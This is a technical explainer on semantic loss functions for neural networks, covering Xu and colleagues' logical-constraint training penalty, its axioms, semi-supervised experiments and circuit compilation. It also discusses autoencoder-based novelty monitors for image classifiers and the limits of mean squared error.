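# Semantic loss functions for neural networks: training with logical and class-structure constraints, and their use in safety monitors

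## What a loss function measures and what pixel error leaves out

A semantic loss function scores a neural network by what its outputs mean, whereas an ordinary loss function scores it by how far each output is from a target number. Researchers have used the name for two different calculations. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), it is a penalty during training that pushes a network towards outputs that satisfy a logical rule. In *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021), it is a test inside a safety monitor. A second network rebuilds the image that a classifier has just labelled, and the monitor raises an alarm if the classifier labels the rebuilt image differently.

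### Classifiers and how a loss trains them

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans. The picture enters as a list of numbers. Each artificial neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. Each layer of neurons passes its results to the next, and the last layer has one neuron per class. Training adjusts the weights using pictures that come with the right answer, called a label. Pictures held back from training then show how well the network has learned. If the three classes are equally common, a network that gets a third of the pictures right is doing no better than guessing.

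The last layer first produces raw scores, which can be any numbers, such as 2 for dog, 1 for bear and 0 for human. Two standard functions turn these scores into values between 0 and 1. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (Berzal, 2025) describes both. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), handles each score z separately, giving 0.881, 0.731 and 0.500. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Softmax outputs always add up to 1, so they suit a choice between mutually exclusive classes. The sigmoid suits questions that can have the answer "yes" at the same time, such as whether a picture contains a dog and whether it contains a human, because its outputs don't have to add up to 1. People read both kinds of output as probabilities, but neither formula ensures that those probabilities are accurate.

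A loss function expresses the mismatch between a network's outputs and the right answers as a single number, where lower is better. Counting mistakes works poorly as a training loss because, as Cho (2025) explains in *Machine Learning*, a tiny change to the weights almost never flips an answer, so the count stays flat and doesn't show which way to adjust them. Training therefore needs a loss that varies smoothly with the weights and so has a gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to every weight. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the loss as the height of a surface over all possible settings of the weights. The gradient points uphill, so training takes repeated steps in the opposite direction, and a parameter called the learning rate controls their size.

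The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. If the animal is a dog, the softmax outputs above give a loss of −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. If it is a human, the loss is −ln 0.090, or about 2.41, because the loss rises steeply as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. The gradient with respect to the raw scores is output minus target. For a dog that is −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so a gradient descent step raises the score for dog and lowers the other two. With sigmoid outputs, the loss has one term per output, −ln p where the label is "true" and −ln(1 − p) where it is "false".

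Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. Berzal recommends it when the target is continuous, as pixel brightness is.

Cross-entropy with softmax outputs depends only on the probability of the correct class. The loss for the dog picture is 0.41 whether the remaining 0.335 of probability is mostly on bear or mostly on human, even if one of those confusions is much worse than the other. Cross-entropy can't be computed for a picture without a label. The formula also leaves out anything else people know about the classes and how they relate.

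### Rules about outputs

Such knowledge can be written in logic. The animal classifier has three Boolean variables, each either true or false: D for dog, B for bear, and H for human. A constraint is a logical sentence about the variables that every correct answer satisfies. If each picture shows one animal, the right rule is the exactly-one constraint, which requires one variable to be true and the others false. Xu and colleagues build it from two kinds of clause. "D or B or H" requires at least one variable to be true. "Not D or not B", with the matching clauses for the other two pairs, prevents any two from being true at once.

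Three variables allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments of true and false. Only three are satisfying assignments, meaning they make the constraint true: dog alone, bear alone and human alone. The other five have no animal, two animals or all three. The constraint does not specify which satisfying assignment is right for a given picture, so it is weaker than a label but holds for every picture, including unlabelled ones.

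Logical constraints can't be used directly in training because a network outputs numbers such as 0.881, which are neither true nor false. Rounding the outputs and checking the constraint gives a yes or a no, but like a count of mistakes, that result usually stays the same when the outputs change slightly, so it gives training no gradient to follow. Xu and colleagues get a smooth quantity by treating the outputs as probabilities and taking the negative logarithm of the chance that a random draw from them satisfies the constraint.

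### Autoencoders and runtime monitors

The other use of the name comes from autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. A common training set is MNIST, a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28, or 784 brightness values. An autoencoder for these images might compress the 784 values through a layer of 50 and expand them back to 784. It needs no labels, because the target is the input itself. Since 50 numbers cannot represent every possible image, training favours whatever the training images have in common. The reconstruction error is the difference between an input and its rebuilt version, and engineers usually measure it with MSE.

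That error can serve as a warning. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) describes a runtime monitor as a system that runs alongside a deployed network without altering it and raises an alert when something looks unsafe. The monitor can watch the network's inputs, inner layers or outputs. One use is to catch inputs unlike the training data, including objects of a new class, for which networks tend to give wrong answers with high confidence. If the animal classifier is shown a giraffe, its three softmax outputs still add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

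A novel input is one whose class was absent from the training data. A simple monitor flags an input as novel when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. This assumes that an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar inputs poorly. A missed novelty (called a false negative in much of the literature) is a novel input that the monitor accepts, and a false alarm (or false positive) is a known input that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more novel inputs but also causes more false alarms, until the monitor flags every input and is useless.

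Autoencoders do not always reconstruct anomalies badly. In an MNIST experiment in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026), the digits 4, 5 and 7 counted as normal and the rest as anomalies. The autoencoder reconstructed an 8 with a large error but a 1 with a small one, because the 1 lay within the broad range of images it had learned to reproduce. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) reports a related failure for an autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s. One region of its compressed codes had low reconstruction loss but contained few real digits, and an image built from that region mixed features of both digits. These failures arise because the autoencoder can reproduce images unlike those it was trained on, but the way the error is measured can also hide a bad reconstruction.

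### Ten pixels and a grey cast

For two images x and y with N pixels each, the mean squared error is MSE = (1/N) · Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)². An MNIST-sized image has N = 784 pixels, with brightness scaled here from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing ten pixels can be enough to close the open left side of a 3 and turn it into an 8. If all ten change from black to white, the MSE between the two images is 10/784, or about 0.0128.

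A second change to the original 3 shifts every pixel by 0.113, making dark pixels lighter and bright ones darker so that all values stay between 0 and 1. The result is a slightly washed-out 3. Each pixel contributes a squared error of 0.113², so the average is again about 0.0128.

Suppose an autoencoder that has never trained on 8s receives one and reconstructs it as a neat 3. The MSE could be as low as 0.0128, the same as for a familiar 3 reconstructed slightly too pale. A monitor that uses a threshold on MSE could not flag the first image without also flagging the second.

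Ten pixels is a low figure for real handwriting. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an automatic procedure for such edits. It altered about 26 pixels on average, and human judges agreed that the digit had changed in 55% of the cases tested. Fully changing 25 pixels gives an MSE of about 0.032, the same as shifting every pixel by 0.179. That shift adds a more visible grey cast, but a 3 under it is still plainly a 3, so the example still holds with more realistic numbers.

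Mean squared error (MSE) can also be a poor measure of how distorted a photograph looks. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, distorted a portrait of Einstein in several ways and computed the MSE on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A uniform change in brightness gave an MSE of 309 and left the picture looking almost untouched. A heavy blur gave 308 but made it look ruined. Shifting the portrait slightly to one side gave 871, with hardly any loss of visible quality.

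The MSE formula adds up one term per pixel, so no term depends on the neighbouring pixels. Wang and Bovik point out that shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way destroys the picture but leaves the MSE unchanged. Squaring also removes the sign of each error, and every pixel carries the same weight. Berzal shows that minimising MSE is statistically optimal when the errors are independent Gaussian noise with the same spread everywhere. Ten white pixels that line up and close a loop break that assumption. In *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) note that in a street scene, a small error on a traffic light can matter far more than a larger one in a flat stretch of background, and that MSE does not distinguish the two.

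MSE is still a reasonable loss for training. It is smooth, and both it and its gradient are easy to compute, which is largely why engineers have relied on it for more than fifty years. However, a low MSE is not reliable evidence that the content of an image has been preserved.

A better measure of visual similarity helps only partly. The structural similarity index, for example, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and it is more sensitive to blur than MSE is. Tavakolian and colleagues observe that it still ignores whether a damaged patch belongs to an important object or to the background. More generally, Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. This is because such a distance could be used to classify a new image by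 finding its nearest labelled neighbour. A monitor that compares images by class therefore needs a source of class information. The system it watches already contains a classifier, but that classifier may make mistakes.

### Two meanings of one name

Rausch and colleagues' monitor gives the original image and the autoencoder's copy to the same classification network and treats the input as known only if the network assigns both to the same class. They call the result of this comparison a "semantic error" in one place and a "semantic loss" in another, and they use it in place of the earlier threshold on MSE.

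The monitor's comparison has little in common with the penalty of Xu and colleagues, except that both are meant to score meaning. Their penalty acts during training, so it must have a gradient. It needs a written constraint, but no autoencoder or second image. The monitor makes its comparison after training, on a system already in use. This comparison involves no logical constraint, and a result of "same" or "different" is enough because it doesn't need a gradient. The autoencoder inside the monitor still learns by minimising MSE. A network that scores well on one measure can score badly on the other. For example, a classifier that confidently calls a giraffe a dog satisfies the exactly-one constraint almost perfectly.

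From here on, *semantic loss* means only the training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network's outputs, sampled independently, satisfy a given constraint. *Semantic error* means the monitor's comparison of a classifier's outputs for an input and for its reconstruction, even where the monitor's authors call it a loss.

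## The semantic loss of a logical constraint

### The definition

For a constraint α and a network's outputs p, Xu and colleagues define the semantic loss as

Lˢ(α, p) ∝ −log Σ₍ₓ ⊨ α₎ [ Π₍ᵢ: ₓ ⊨ Xᵢ₎ pᵢ · Π₍ᵢ: ₓ ⊨ ¬Xᵢ₎ (1 − pᵢ) ]

Here p is the list of outputs p₁, p₂, … pₙ, each between 0 and 1, and pᵢ serves as the probability that the Boolean variable Xᵢ is true. An assignment x makes each variable true or false, and x ⊨ α means that x makes α true. The sum therefore includes only the assignments that satisfy α.

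Each term in the sum corresponds to one assignment x that satisfies the constraint. The term multiplies together the output pᵢ for each variable that is true in x and 1 − pᵢ for each variable that is false in x (¬ means "not"). This gives the probability of drawing exactly x if each variable is independently true with probability pᵢ. The sum is therefore the probability that a random draw satisfies the constraint. Taking the negative logarithm gives a loss that is 0 when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Information theorists call the negative logarithm of an event's probability its self-information, or surprise.

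The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the definition does not fix the constant factor or the base of the logarithm, which only changes that factor. The numbers below use natural logarithms and a factor of 1.

### A decision without a label

Suppose the animal classifier gives 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for bear and 0.1 for human. The three satisfying assignments of the exactly-one constraint then have these probabilities:

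- dog alone: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- bear alone: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- human alone: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The probabilities of the assignments that satisfy the rule add up to 0.582, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. The other 0.418 is on assignments that break the rule, including 0.216 on "no animal at all" and 0.126 on "dog and bear, but no human".

With outputs of 0.98 for dog and 0.01 each for bear and human, the sum rises to 0.961 and the loss drops to about 0.04. The loss would be the same if the 0.98 were on bear or human. If the picture shows a human, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, but the semantic loss is still about 0.04. A low semantic loss means that the network has settled on one class, which may be the wrong one.

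The slopes of the loss show which class training will favour. At (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a small increase in the dog output lowers the loss by 0.79 times the increase. A small increase in the bear output raises the loss by about 0.67 times the increase, and one in the human output raises it by about 0.65 times. A gradient descent step on the separate outputs therefore raises dog and lowers the other two, so a class with a clear lead moves further ahead. At an exact three-way tie of one third each, the loss is 0.81 but all three slopes are zero. The constraint therefore can't break the tie, and in practice the labelled data does.

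### The axioms

Many other formulas would also decrease as the outputs approach a satisfying assignment. In *Mutual Exclusivity Loss for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning*, Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016) had already trained networks with the negative of the same exactly-one sum, without the logarithm, which would give a loss of −0.582 in the example. Xu and colleagues justify their formula by listing axioms, which are properties that a loss for logical constraints should have, and proving that only their formula satisfies all of them, up to a constant factor.

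*Monotonicity* means that if α implies β, the loss for α must be at least as large as the loss for β at the same outputs. "Exactly one animal" implies the looser rule "at least one animal", which fails only when there is no animal. In the example, the looser rule therefore has probability 1 − 0.216 = 0.784 and a loss of 0.24, compared with 0.54 for the stricter rule.

Logically equivalent constraints therefore have equal losses, since each implies the other and neither loss can be smaller. The exactly-one constraint has a loss of 0.54 whether it is written as separate clauses or as a list of the three permitted cases, because the loss depends on the constraint only through the set of assignments that satisfy it. Losses that translate a constraint piece by piece into fuzzy logic generally lack this property.

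*Identity* requires zero loss when the outputs are all exactly 0 or 1 and the constraint specifies that same assignment. For example, outputs of (1, 0, 0) have zero loss under the constraint "dog, not bear, not human". Together with monotonicity, identity implies that any assignment of 0s and 1s that satisfies a constraint has zero loss.

*Label-literal correspondence* requires the semantic loss to be proportional to −log p for the constraint "dog" on its own and to −log(1 − p) for "not dog", where p is the predicted probability of "dog". These are the cross-entropy terms for a sigmoid output, so a label is a special case of a constraint.

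*Differentiability* requires the loss to vary smoothly with the outputs, and to move in only one direction as any single output rises. The formula meets this requirement wherever the loss is finite, because the probability inside the logarithm changes linearly with each output when the others are fixed. In the example, that probability equals 0.26 + 0.46 times the dog output. Xu and colleagues call this property highly desirable for learning, but they don't use it in their uniqueness proof.

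### Where independent sampling comes in

These axioms aren't enough to determine the formula, so the paper's appendix adds several more. *Truth* sets the loss of an always-true sentence to zero. Two *symmetry* axioms require the loss to stay the same after renaming the variables or swapping true and false throughout. The other two, *additive independence* and *exponential additivity*, do the most to determine the formula.

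Additive independence states that if two constraints share no variables, the loss for both together is the sum of their separate losses. A complete assignment such as "dog, not bear, not human" is a conjunction of three statements about different variables, so its loss must be −ln 0.7 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 = 0.685. This equals −ln(0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9), or −ln 0.504. The axiom therefore introduces independent sampling into the loss, because 0.504 is the probability of drawing this assignment when each variable is sampled independently.

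The rule that losses add doesn't apply to constraints that share variables. For the outputs in the example, "at least one" has a loss of 0.24 and "at most one" has a loss of 0.23. Their conjunction, the exactly-one constraint, has a loss of 0.54, which is more than the sum of the two.

Exponential additivity applies to constraints joined by "or". It requires some constant K for which K to the power −L adds up over constraints that cannot be true together. Any constraint is an "or" of its satisfying assignments, which exclude one another just as "dog alone", "bear alone" and "human alone" do. K to the power −L for the whole constraint is therefore a sum with one term per satisfying assignment, each equal to that assignment's probability raised to some common power a. The truth axiom then requires a = 1, because "true or false" always holds for a single variable, and so pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ must equal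 1 for every p. This gives the definition of semantic loss. Xu and colleagues derive it more briefly by noting that K to the power −L obeys the standard axioms of probability.

The theorem is sound, but two of its premises are close to its conclusion. Exponential additivity nearly states that the loss is the logarithm of a probability, and additive independence determines which probability. Someone who rejects either premise can use another loss without contradiction. For a single label, for instance, Sajjadi and colleagues' loss is linear in p, whereas label-literal correspondence requires a logarithm. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call independence a modelling choice and point to models that represent dependent variables jointly. The section on what training with constraints does not secure discusses the harm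 this choice can do. Uniqueness also does not imply better accuracy, which only experiments can establish.

### Adding the loss to training

The semantic loss can't train a classifier alone. A network that answered "dog" to every picture with complete confidence would have zero semantic loss on all of them. Xu and colleagues therefore add it to the usual loss:

total loss = existing loss + w · semantic loss

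The engineer chooses the weight w, which must be positive. Labelled pictures can contribute to both terms, while unlabelled pictures contribute only to the semantic loss, because it needs no label. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) gives this as the reason such added terms suit semi-supervised learning, meaning training on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

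Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* shows that an unlabelled picture carries no information under the usual reading of a classifier's outputs. If the class probabilities add up to 1, the probability that the picture belongs to one of the classes is 1 whatever the network's weights, so the logarithm of that probability is always 0 and has zero gradient.

Softmax outputs more naturally describe one draw from all the classes than a separate draw for each class. If 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the probabilities for a single draw from three classes, exactly one class always comes up, so the exactly-one constraint is certain to hold and the loss would be zero. Semantic loss is instead defined by sampling each variable independently, which can produce more than one class or none, and the loss is therefore 0.54. The whole training signal in this case comes from the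 independent sampling.

Pushing a network towards confident answers improves accuracy only if the classes form fairly distinct clusters with few examples in between, an assumption Grandvalet and Bengio make explicit. A network is usually unsure about inputs near its decision boundary, the line between regions where it gives different answers. Making it confident about all the unlabelled examples moves the boundary away from them and into the sparse region between clusters. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane. A straight line that separates a handful of labelled points passes through many unlabelled ones, and adding the semantic loss shifts the line into the gap.

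That pressure doesn't help when the clusters don't match the classes. In one of Grandvalet and Bengio's experiments, with artificial data and a related loss, the true class boundary ran through the middle of each cluster. They chose the weight of the unlabelled term by cross-validation, training on part of the labelled data and checking on the rest. The chosen weights were close to zero, so the unlabelled data did no damage, and the error was nearly identical to that of training on the labels alone.

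### Comparison with entropy

The related loss was entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy regularisation adds it to the training loss, so that low-entropy (confident) predictions score better. For a classifier with softmax outputs, it has much the same effect as the semantic loss of the exactly-one constraint:

| Outputs | Semantic loss | Entropy |
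|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.81 | 1.10 |

The semantic loss of the exactly-one constraint and the entropy of the class probabilities are both zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when the classes share it equally. With two classes, p₁ + p₂ = 1, so the exactly-one sum p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) simplifies to p₁² + p₂². The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, which is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a generalisation of entropy.

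With more classes, entropy and semantic loss diverge. An even spread over ten classes has an entropy of 2.30 but a semantic loss of 0.95. For softmax outputs, the exactly-one loss stays below 1 for any number of classes.

Neither entropy nor semantic loss is consistently better in experiments on ordinary classification. On MNIST with 100 labels, though, Xu and colleagues got 96.27% test accuracy with entropy and 98.38% with semantic loss, after the same amount of tuning. With 1,000 labels, the accuracies were closer, at 98.32% with entropy and 98.78% with semantic loss.

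Sajjadi and colleagues tested their version, which omits the logarithm, with only 1% of the labels kept. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, its error rate was 19.02%, compared with 21.12% for entropy. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, its error rate was 15.30%, about the same as entropy's 15.23%. Training on the labels alone gave much higher error rates of 26.77% on NORB and 21.53% on SVHN.

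*Semantic and Generalized Entropy Loss Functions for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning* (Gajowniczek, Liang and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the original paper, reported the opposite ranking. With 100 labels, Rényi entropy reached 98.21% accuracy on MNIST and semantic loss 97.98%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey-scale images of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, the figures were 88.89% and 87.65%. Rényi entropy has an extra adjustable setting, its order, which was tuned over nine values, and this may account for part of its lead. These differences are small compared with the gain from either loss over using no unlabelled data.

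Semantic loss and entropy differ in kind when the constraint is something other than a choice of one class. If the animal classifier has three separate sigmoid outputs, all at 0, the entropy is zero because every output is certain, but the exactly-one loss is infinite because the outputs describe a picture with no animal. Outputs of (1, 0.5, 0.5) are certain to satisfy "at least one animal", so the semantic loss for that constraint is zero even though bear and human are still at 0.5. Semantic loss pushes every output toward 0 or 1 under the exactly-one constraint, but not under every constraint.

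*Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization* (Ahmed, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines the two ideas by adding to the semantic loss an entropy computed only over the satisfying assignments. In the dog example, dividing 0.504, 0.054 and 0.024 by their sum gives 0.87, 0.09 and 0.04, whose entropy is about 0.48. The semantic loss moves probability onto valid answers, and the entropy term concentrates it on one of them.

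In one test, a network had to classify the things mentioned in a sentence and the relation between them. The constraint listed which types of thing each relation can connect, and an answer counted as correct only if the types and the relation were all right. On the ACE05 collection, with 25 labelled examples per relation, accuracy was 21.65% without the unlabelled data and 30.78% with semantic loss. Adding ordinary entropy raised it to 31.13%, and adding the restricted entropy instead raised it to 35.85%. The results were less consistent on SciERC, a collection of scientific abstracts. With five labelled examples per relation, both kinds of entropy slightly lowered average accuracy, from 9.31% to 8.49% and 8.11%, though results for the restricted version varied widely between runs.

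### The semi-supervised experiments of 2018

Xu and colleagues ran their main classification tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. All three are standard collections with ten classes. They set aside 10,000 training images for validation and kept labels on only a small, balanced sample of the rest. For MNIST with 100 labels, that left ten labelled examples of each digit and nearly 50,000 unlabelled images.

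For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the network was a plain one, with five hidden layers and no information about which pixels are neighbours. The researchers added random noise to every pixel, trained for 20 passes through the data and repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. The comparison was with the same network trained on the labelled images alone, and with ladder nets, a leading semi-supervised method of the time. A ladder net minimises a supervised and an unsupervised loss together. Its MNIST version is built on the same base network. Xu and colleagues reported these test accuracies:

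| Collection | Labels | Labelled images only | With semantic loss | Ladder net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 78.46% | 98.38% | 98.94% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.26% | 98.78% | 99.16% |
| MNIST | all | 99.34% | 99.36% | 99.43% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 69.45% | 86.74% | 81.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 500 | 78.12% | 89.49% | 85.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 80.94% | 89.67% | 86.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | all | 89.87% | 89.81% | 90.46% |
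| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.13% | 81.79% | 79.60% |

On MNIST with 100 labels, adding the semantic loss term cut the error rate from about 21.5% to 1.6%. Results varied by about half a percentage point between runs, so chance cannot explain the gain. Ladder nets still did slightly better on MNIST, but the semantic loss beat them by about five points on Fashion-MNIST with 100 labels. With 500 labels, it came within half a point of the accuracy with all labels.

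Confidence alone doesn't explain the improvement. Xu and colleagues also tried self-training, an older method in which the network periodically adopts as labels any predictions to which it gives more than 95% probability. With 100 MNIST labels, this reached only 72.55%, worse than training without the unlabelled images. An adopted label stays fixed even when it is wrong, whereas the semantic loss adds no labels, so the class it favours for an image can change during training. The paper includes Fashion-MNIST examples that the original network got wrong, sometimes confidently, and the network trained with semantic loss got right. These examples show that such corrections happen, but not how often.

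The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence. Limited computing resources allowed only a single trial, so the variation between runs is unknown. The networks also differed slightly from those in the ladder-net work, so Xu and colleagues compare each method's gain over its own baseline, which was 4.66 points for semantic loss and 2.93 for ladder nets. They acknowledge that virtual adversarial training, which penalises a network if its predictions change when the input is altered slightly, had by then beaten their CIFAR-10 result by about five points.

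The experiment also used more than 100 labels, because the researchers chose the weight w using the 10,000 labelled validation images. Someone with only 100 labels could not do that. The advantage was probably modest, since they tried only five weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, and 0.005 was always the best or close to it. A larger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the method depends on the network it starts from. The semantic loss strengthens whichever class the network already ranks highest, so training on the labelled data must first make the network rank the right class highest often enough.

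### Why the gain disappears with all the labels

When every training image had a label, the semantic loss made almost no difference. MNIST accuracy went from 99.34% to 99.36%, Fashion-MNIST from 89.87% to 89.81%, and CIFAR-10 from 90.96% to 90.92%. Xu and colleagues explain that their MNIST network is large enough to fit its training data almost perfectly. Its outputs on those images are then close to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These outputs satisfy the exactly-one constraint, so the semantic loss is near zero and contributes almost no gradient.

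Monotonicity also shows that the constraint adds information only for pictures where the label is missing. The full label "dog, not bear, not human" implies "exactly one animal", so the loss for the label is never smaller than the loss for the constraint. In the worked example, the label's loss is 0.685 and the constraint's is 0.54. Training that drives the label's loss to zero therefore also drives the constraint's loss to zero.

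Sajjadi and colleagues had seen the same decline in benefit on MNIST. Their loss term for unlabelled data cut the error rate from 4.09% to 1.77% when they kept 1% of the labels, but with half the labels the error rate was 0.86% without the term and 0.87% with it.

Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2024), in *Semantic Objective Functions*, later tested semantic loss using all the labels, on a smaller network with sigmoid outputs and MSE as the main loss. On MNIST, semantic loss raised accuracy only from 97.60% to 97.78%, at the smallest weight they tried, 0.0001. When the weight was large enough, accuracy on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST fell below 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. They suspect the large number of minima is the cause. Any confident choice of a single class satisfies the constraint perfectly, so a strong semantic loss can keep the network on a wrong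 class even when the labels contradict it.

A constraint can help even with fully labelled data when the correct answer is a structure with many parts, such as a path through a grid or a ranking of several items. A network may get most of the individual outputs right and still produce something that isn't a path or a ranking. Unlike the constraint in the three-animal example, such constraints can have far too many satisfying assignments to list one by one.

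## Computing the loss for large constraints

The exactly-one constraint for n classes has only n satisfying assignments, but constraints on structured answers usually have far more. A 4-by-4 grid of points has 184 routes between opposite corners that never visit a point twice, and a 12-by-12 grid has about 1.8 × 10²⁹. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) gives the number of valid Sudoku grids as 6.67 × 10²¹. Training must recompute the sum over satisfying assignments for every example at every step, so it can't add this many terms one by one.

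### Weighted model counting

Logicians call a satisfying assignment a "model" of the constraint. The sum inside the semantic loss is therefore a weighted model count, in which each satisfying assignment is weighted by its probability.

This sum is hard to compute even when every output is 0.5. Each of the 2ⁿ assignments then has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the sum equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. A method that computed the semantic loss exactly for any constraint could therefore count the solutions of any logical formula. This makes the task #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions that can each be checked quickly. A polynomial-time method, whose running time is at most some fixed power of the constraint's size, could also be used to determine whether a formula has any solution, which would prove P =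 NP.

Estimating the count is also hard in the worst case. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) show that it is NP-hard to guarantee, with high probability, an estimate within a chosen percentage of the true count, and that the same holds for the gradients used in training. Many useful constraints are much easier than the worst case.

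### From clauses to a circuit

Xu and colleagues avoid the long list by compiling the constraint into a circuit, a graph of "and" and "or" gates in which different satisfying assignments share parts. A compiler works essentially by case analysis. For the animal classifier it starts from four clauses:

- D or B or H
- not D or not B
- not D or not H
- not B or not H

If D is true, the clauses reduce to "not B" and "not H". If D is false, what remains is "B or H" and "not B or not H", which together require exactly one of B and H. Splitting that case on B gives the circuit

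(D and not B and not H) or (not D and ((B and not H) or (not B and H)))

The weighted count comes from replacing every "and" with multiplication, every "or" with addition, each variable with its output pᵢ, and each negated variable with 1 − pᵢ.

The upward pass works from the innermost brackets outwards. With outputs of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for bear and 0.1 for human, the inner brackets give 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which add up to 0.26. Multiplying this by 0.3 for "not D" gives 0.078. The dog branch gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, so the total is 0.582, the same as we got by listing the assignments.

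The downward pass computes every slope in one sweep, starting with 1 at the top of the circuit. An addition passes the number it receives unchanged to each of its inputs. A multiplication passes each input that number times the values of the other inputs. If an entry such as "not B" occurs in several places, the numbers that arrive at those places are added. D receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and "not D" receives 0.26. Raising the dog output raises D and lowers "not D" by the same amount, so the slope of the count is 0.72 − 0.26 = 0.46. Dividing by −0.582 gives the slope of the loss, −0.79.

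Replacing gates with arithmetic gives the right answer only because this circuit has two properties. The first is determinism, which means the inputs of an "or" can never be true together. Without determinism, addition counts the overlap twice. For example, D and B are both true with probability 0.14, so addition would give 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 for "D or B" instead of the true probability, 0.76.

The circuit is also decomposable, meaning that the inputs of an "and" share no variables. Without decomposability, multiplication treats related statements as independent, which is why the losses of "at least one animal" and "at most one animal" do not add up to that of "exactly one". The original clauses have neither property, and applying the same replacements to them gives 1.0 × 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.7 = 2.244, which is too large to be a probability.

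A circuit stays small when many cases lead to the same sub-problem. With ten classes, for instance, many cases require all the remaining classes to be false, and the circuit can compute the product for each set of remaining classes once and reuse it. Each extra class adds a fixed number of gates, so the number of operations grows in proportion to n, the number of classes. Writing out n products of n factors would take a number of operations proportional to n².

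Compilation doesn't remove the hardness. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, and Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) note in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* that this size can be exponential in the size of the constraint. But the slow compilation step runs only once, before training, and Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) explain in *KLay* that every training step then reuses the same circuit with the network's new outputs.

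### Grid paths and sushi rankings

Xu and colleagues tested compiled constraints on two tasks in which every training example had a full label. In one, a network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with a third of its 24 connections removed at random. Each of the network's 24 outputs indicated whether a particular connection belonged to the path. The constraint required only that the chosen connections form a single path between the two points, so the network had to learn from the labels which path was shortest. The researchers used 60% of the 1,600 examples for training.

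The other task used the sushi preferences of 5,000 people. The network received a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and had to predict how the same person ranked four others. It had 16 outputs, one for each pairing of a kind with a place in the ranking. Of the 65,536 possible assignments, only 24 are rankings. Test accuracies were as follows:

| Task | Training | Whole answer right | Valid answer | Single outputs right |
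|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Labels only | 5.62% | 6.99% | 85.91% |
| Grid paths | With semantic loss | 28.51% | 69.89% | 83.14% |
| Sushi rankings | Labels only | 1.01% | 2.72% | 75.78% |
| Sushi rankings | With semantic loss | 13.59% | 55.28% | 72.43% |

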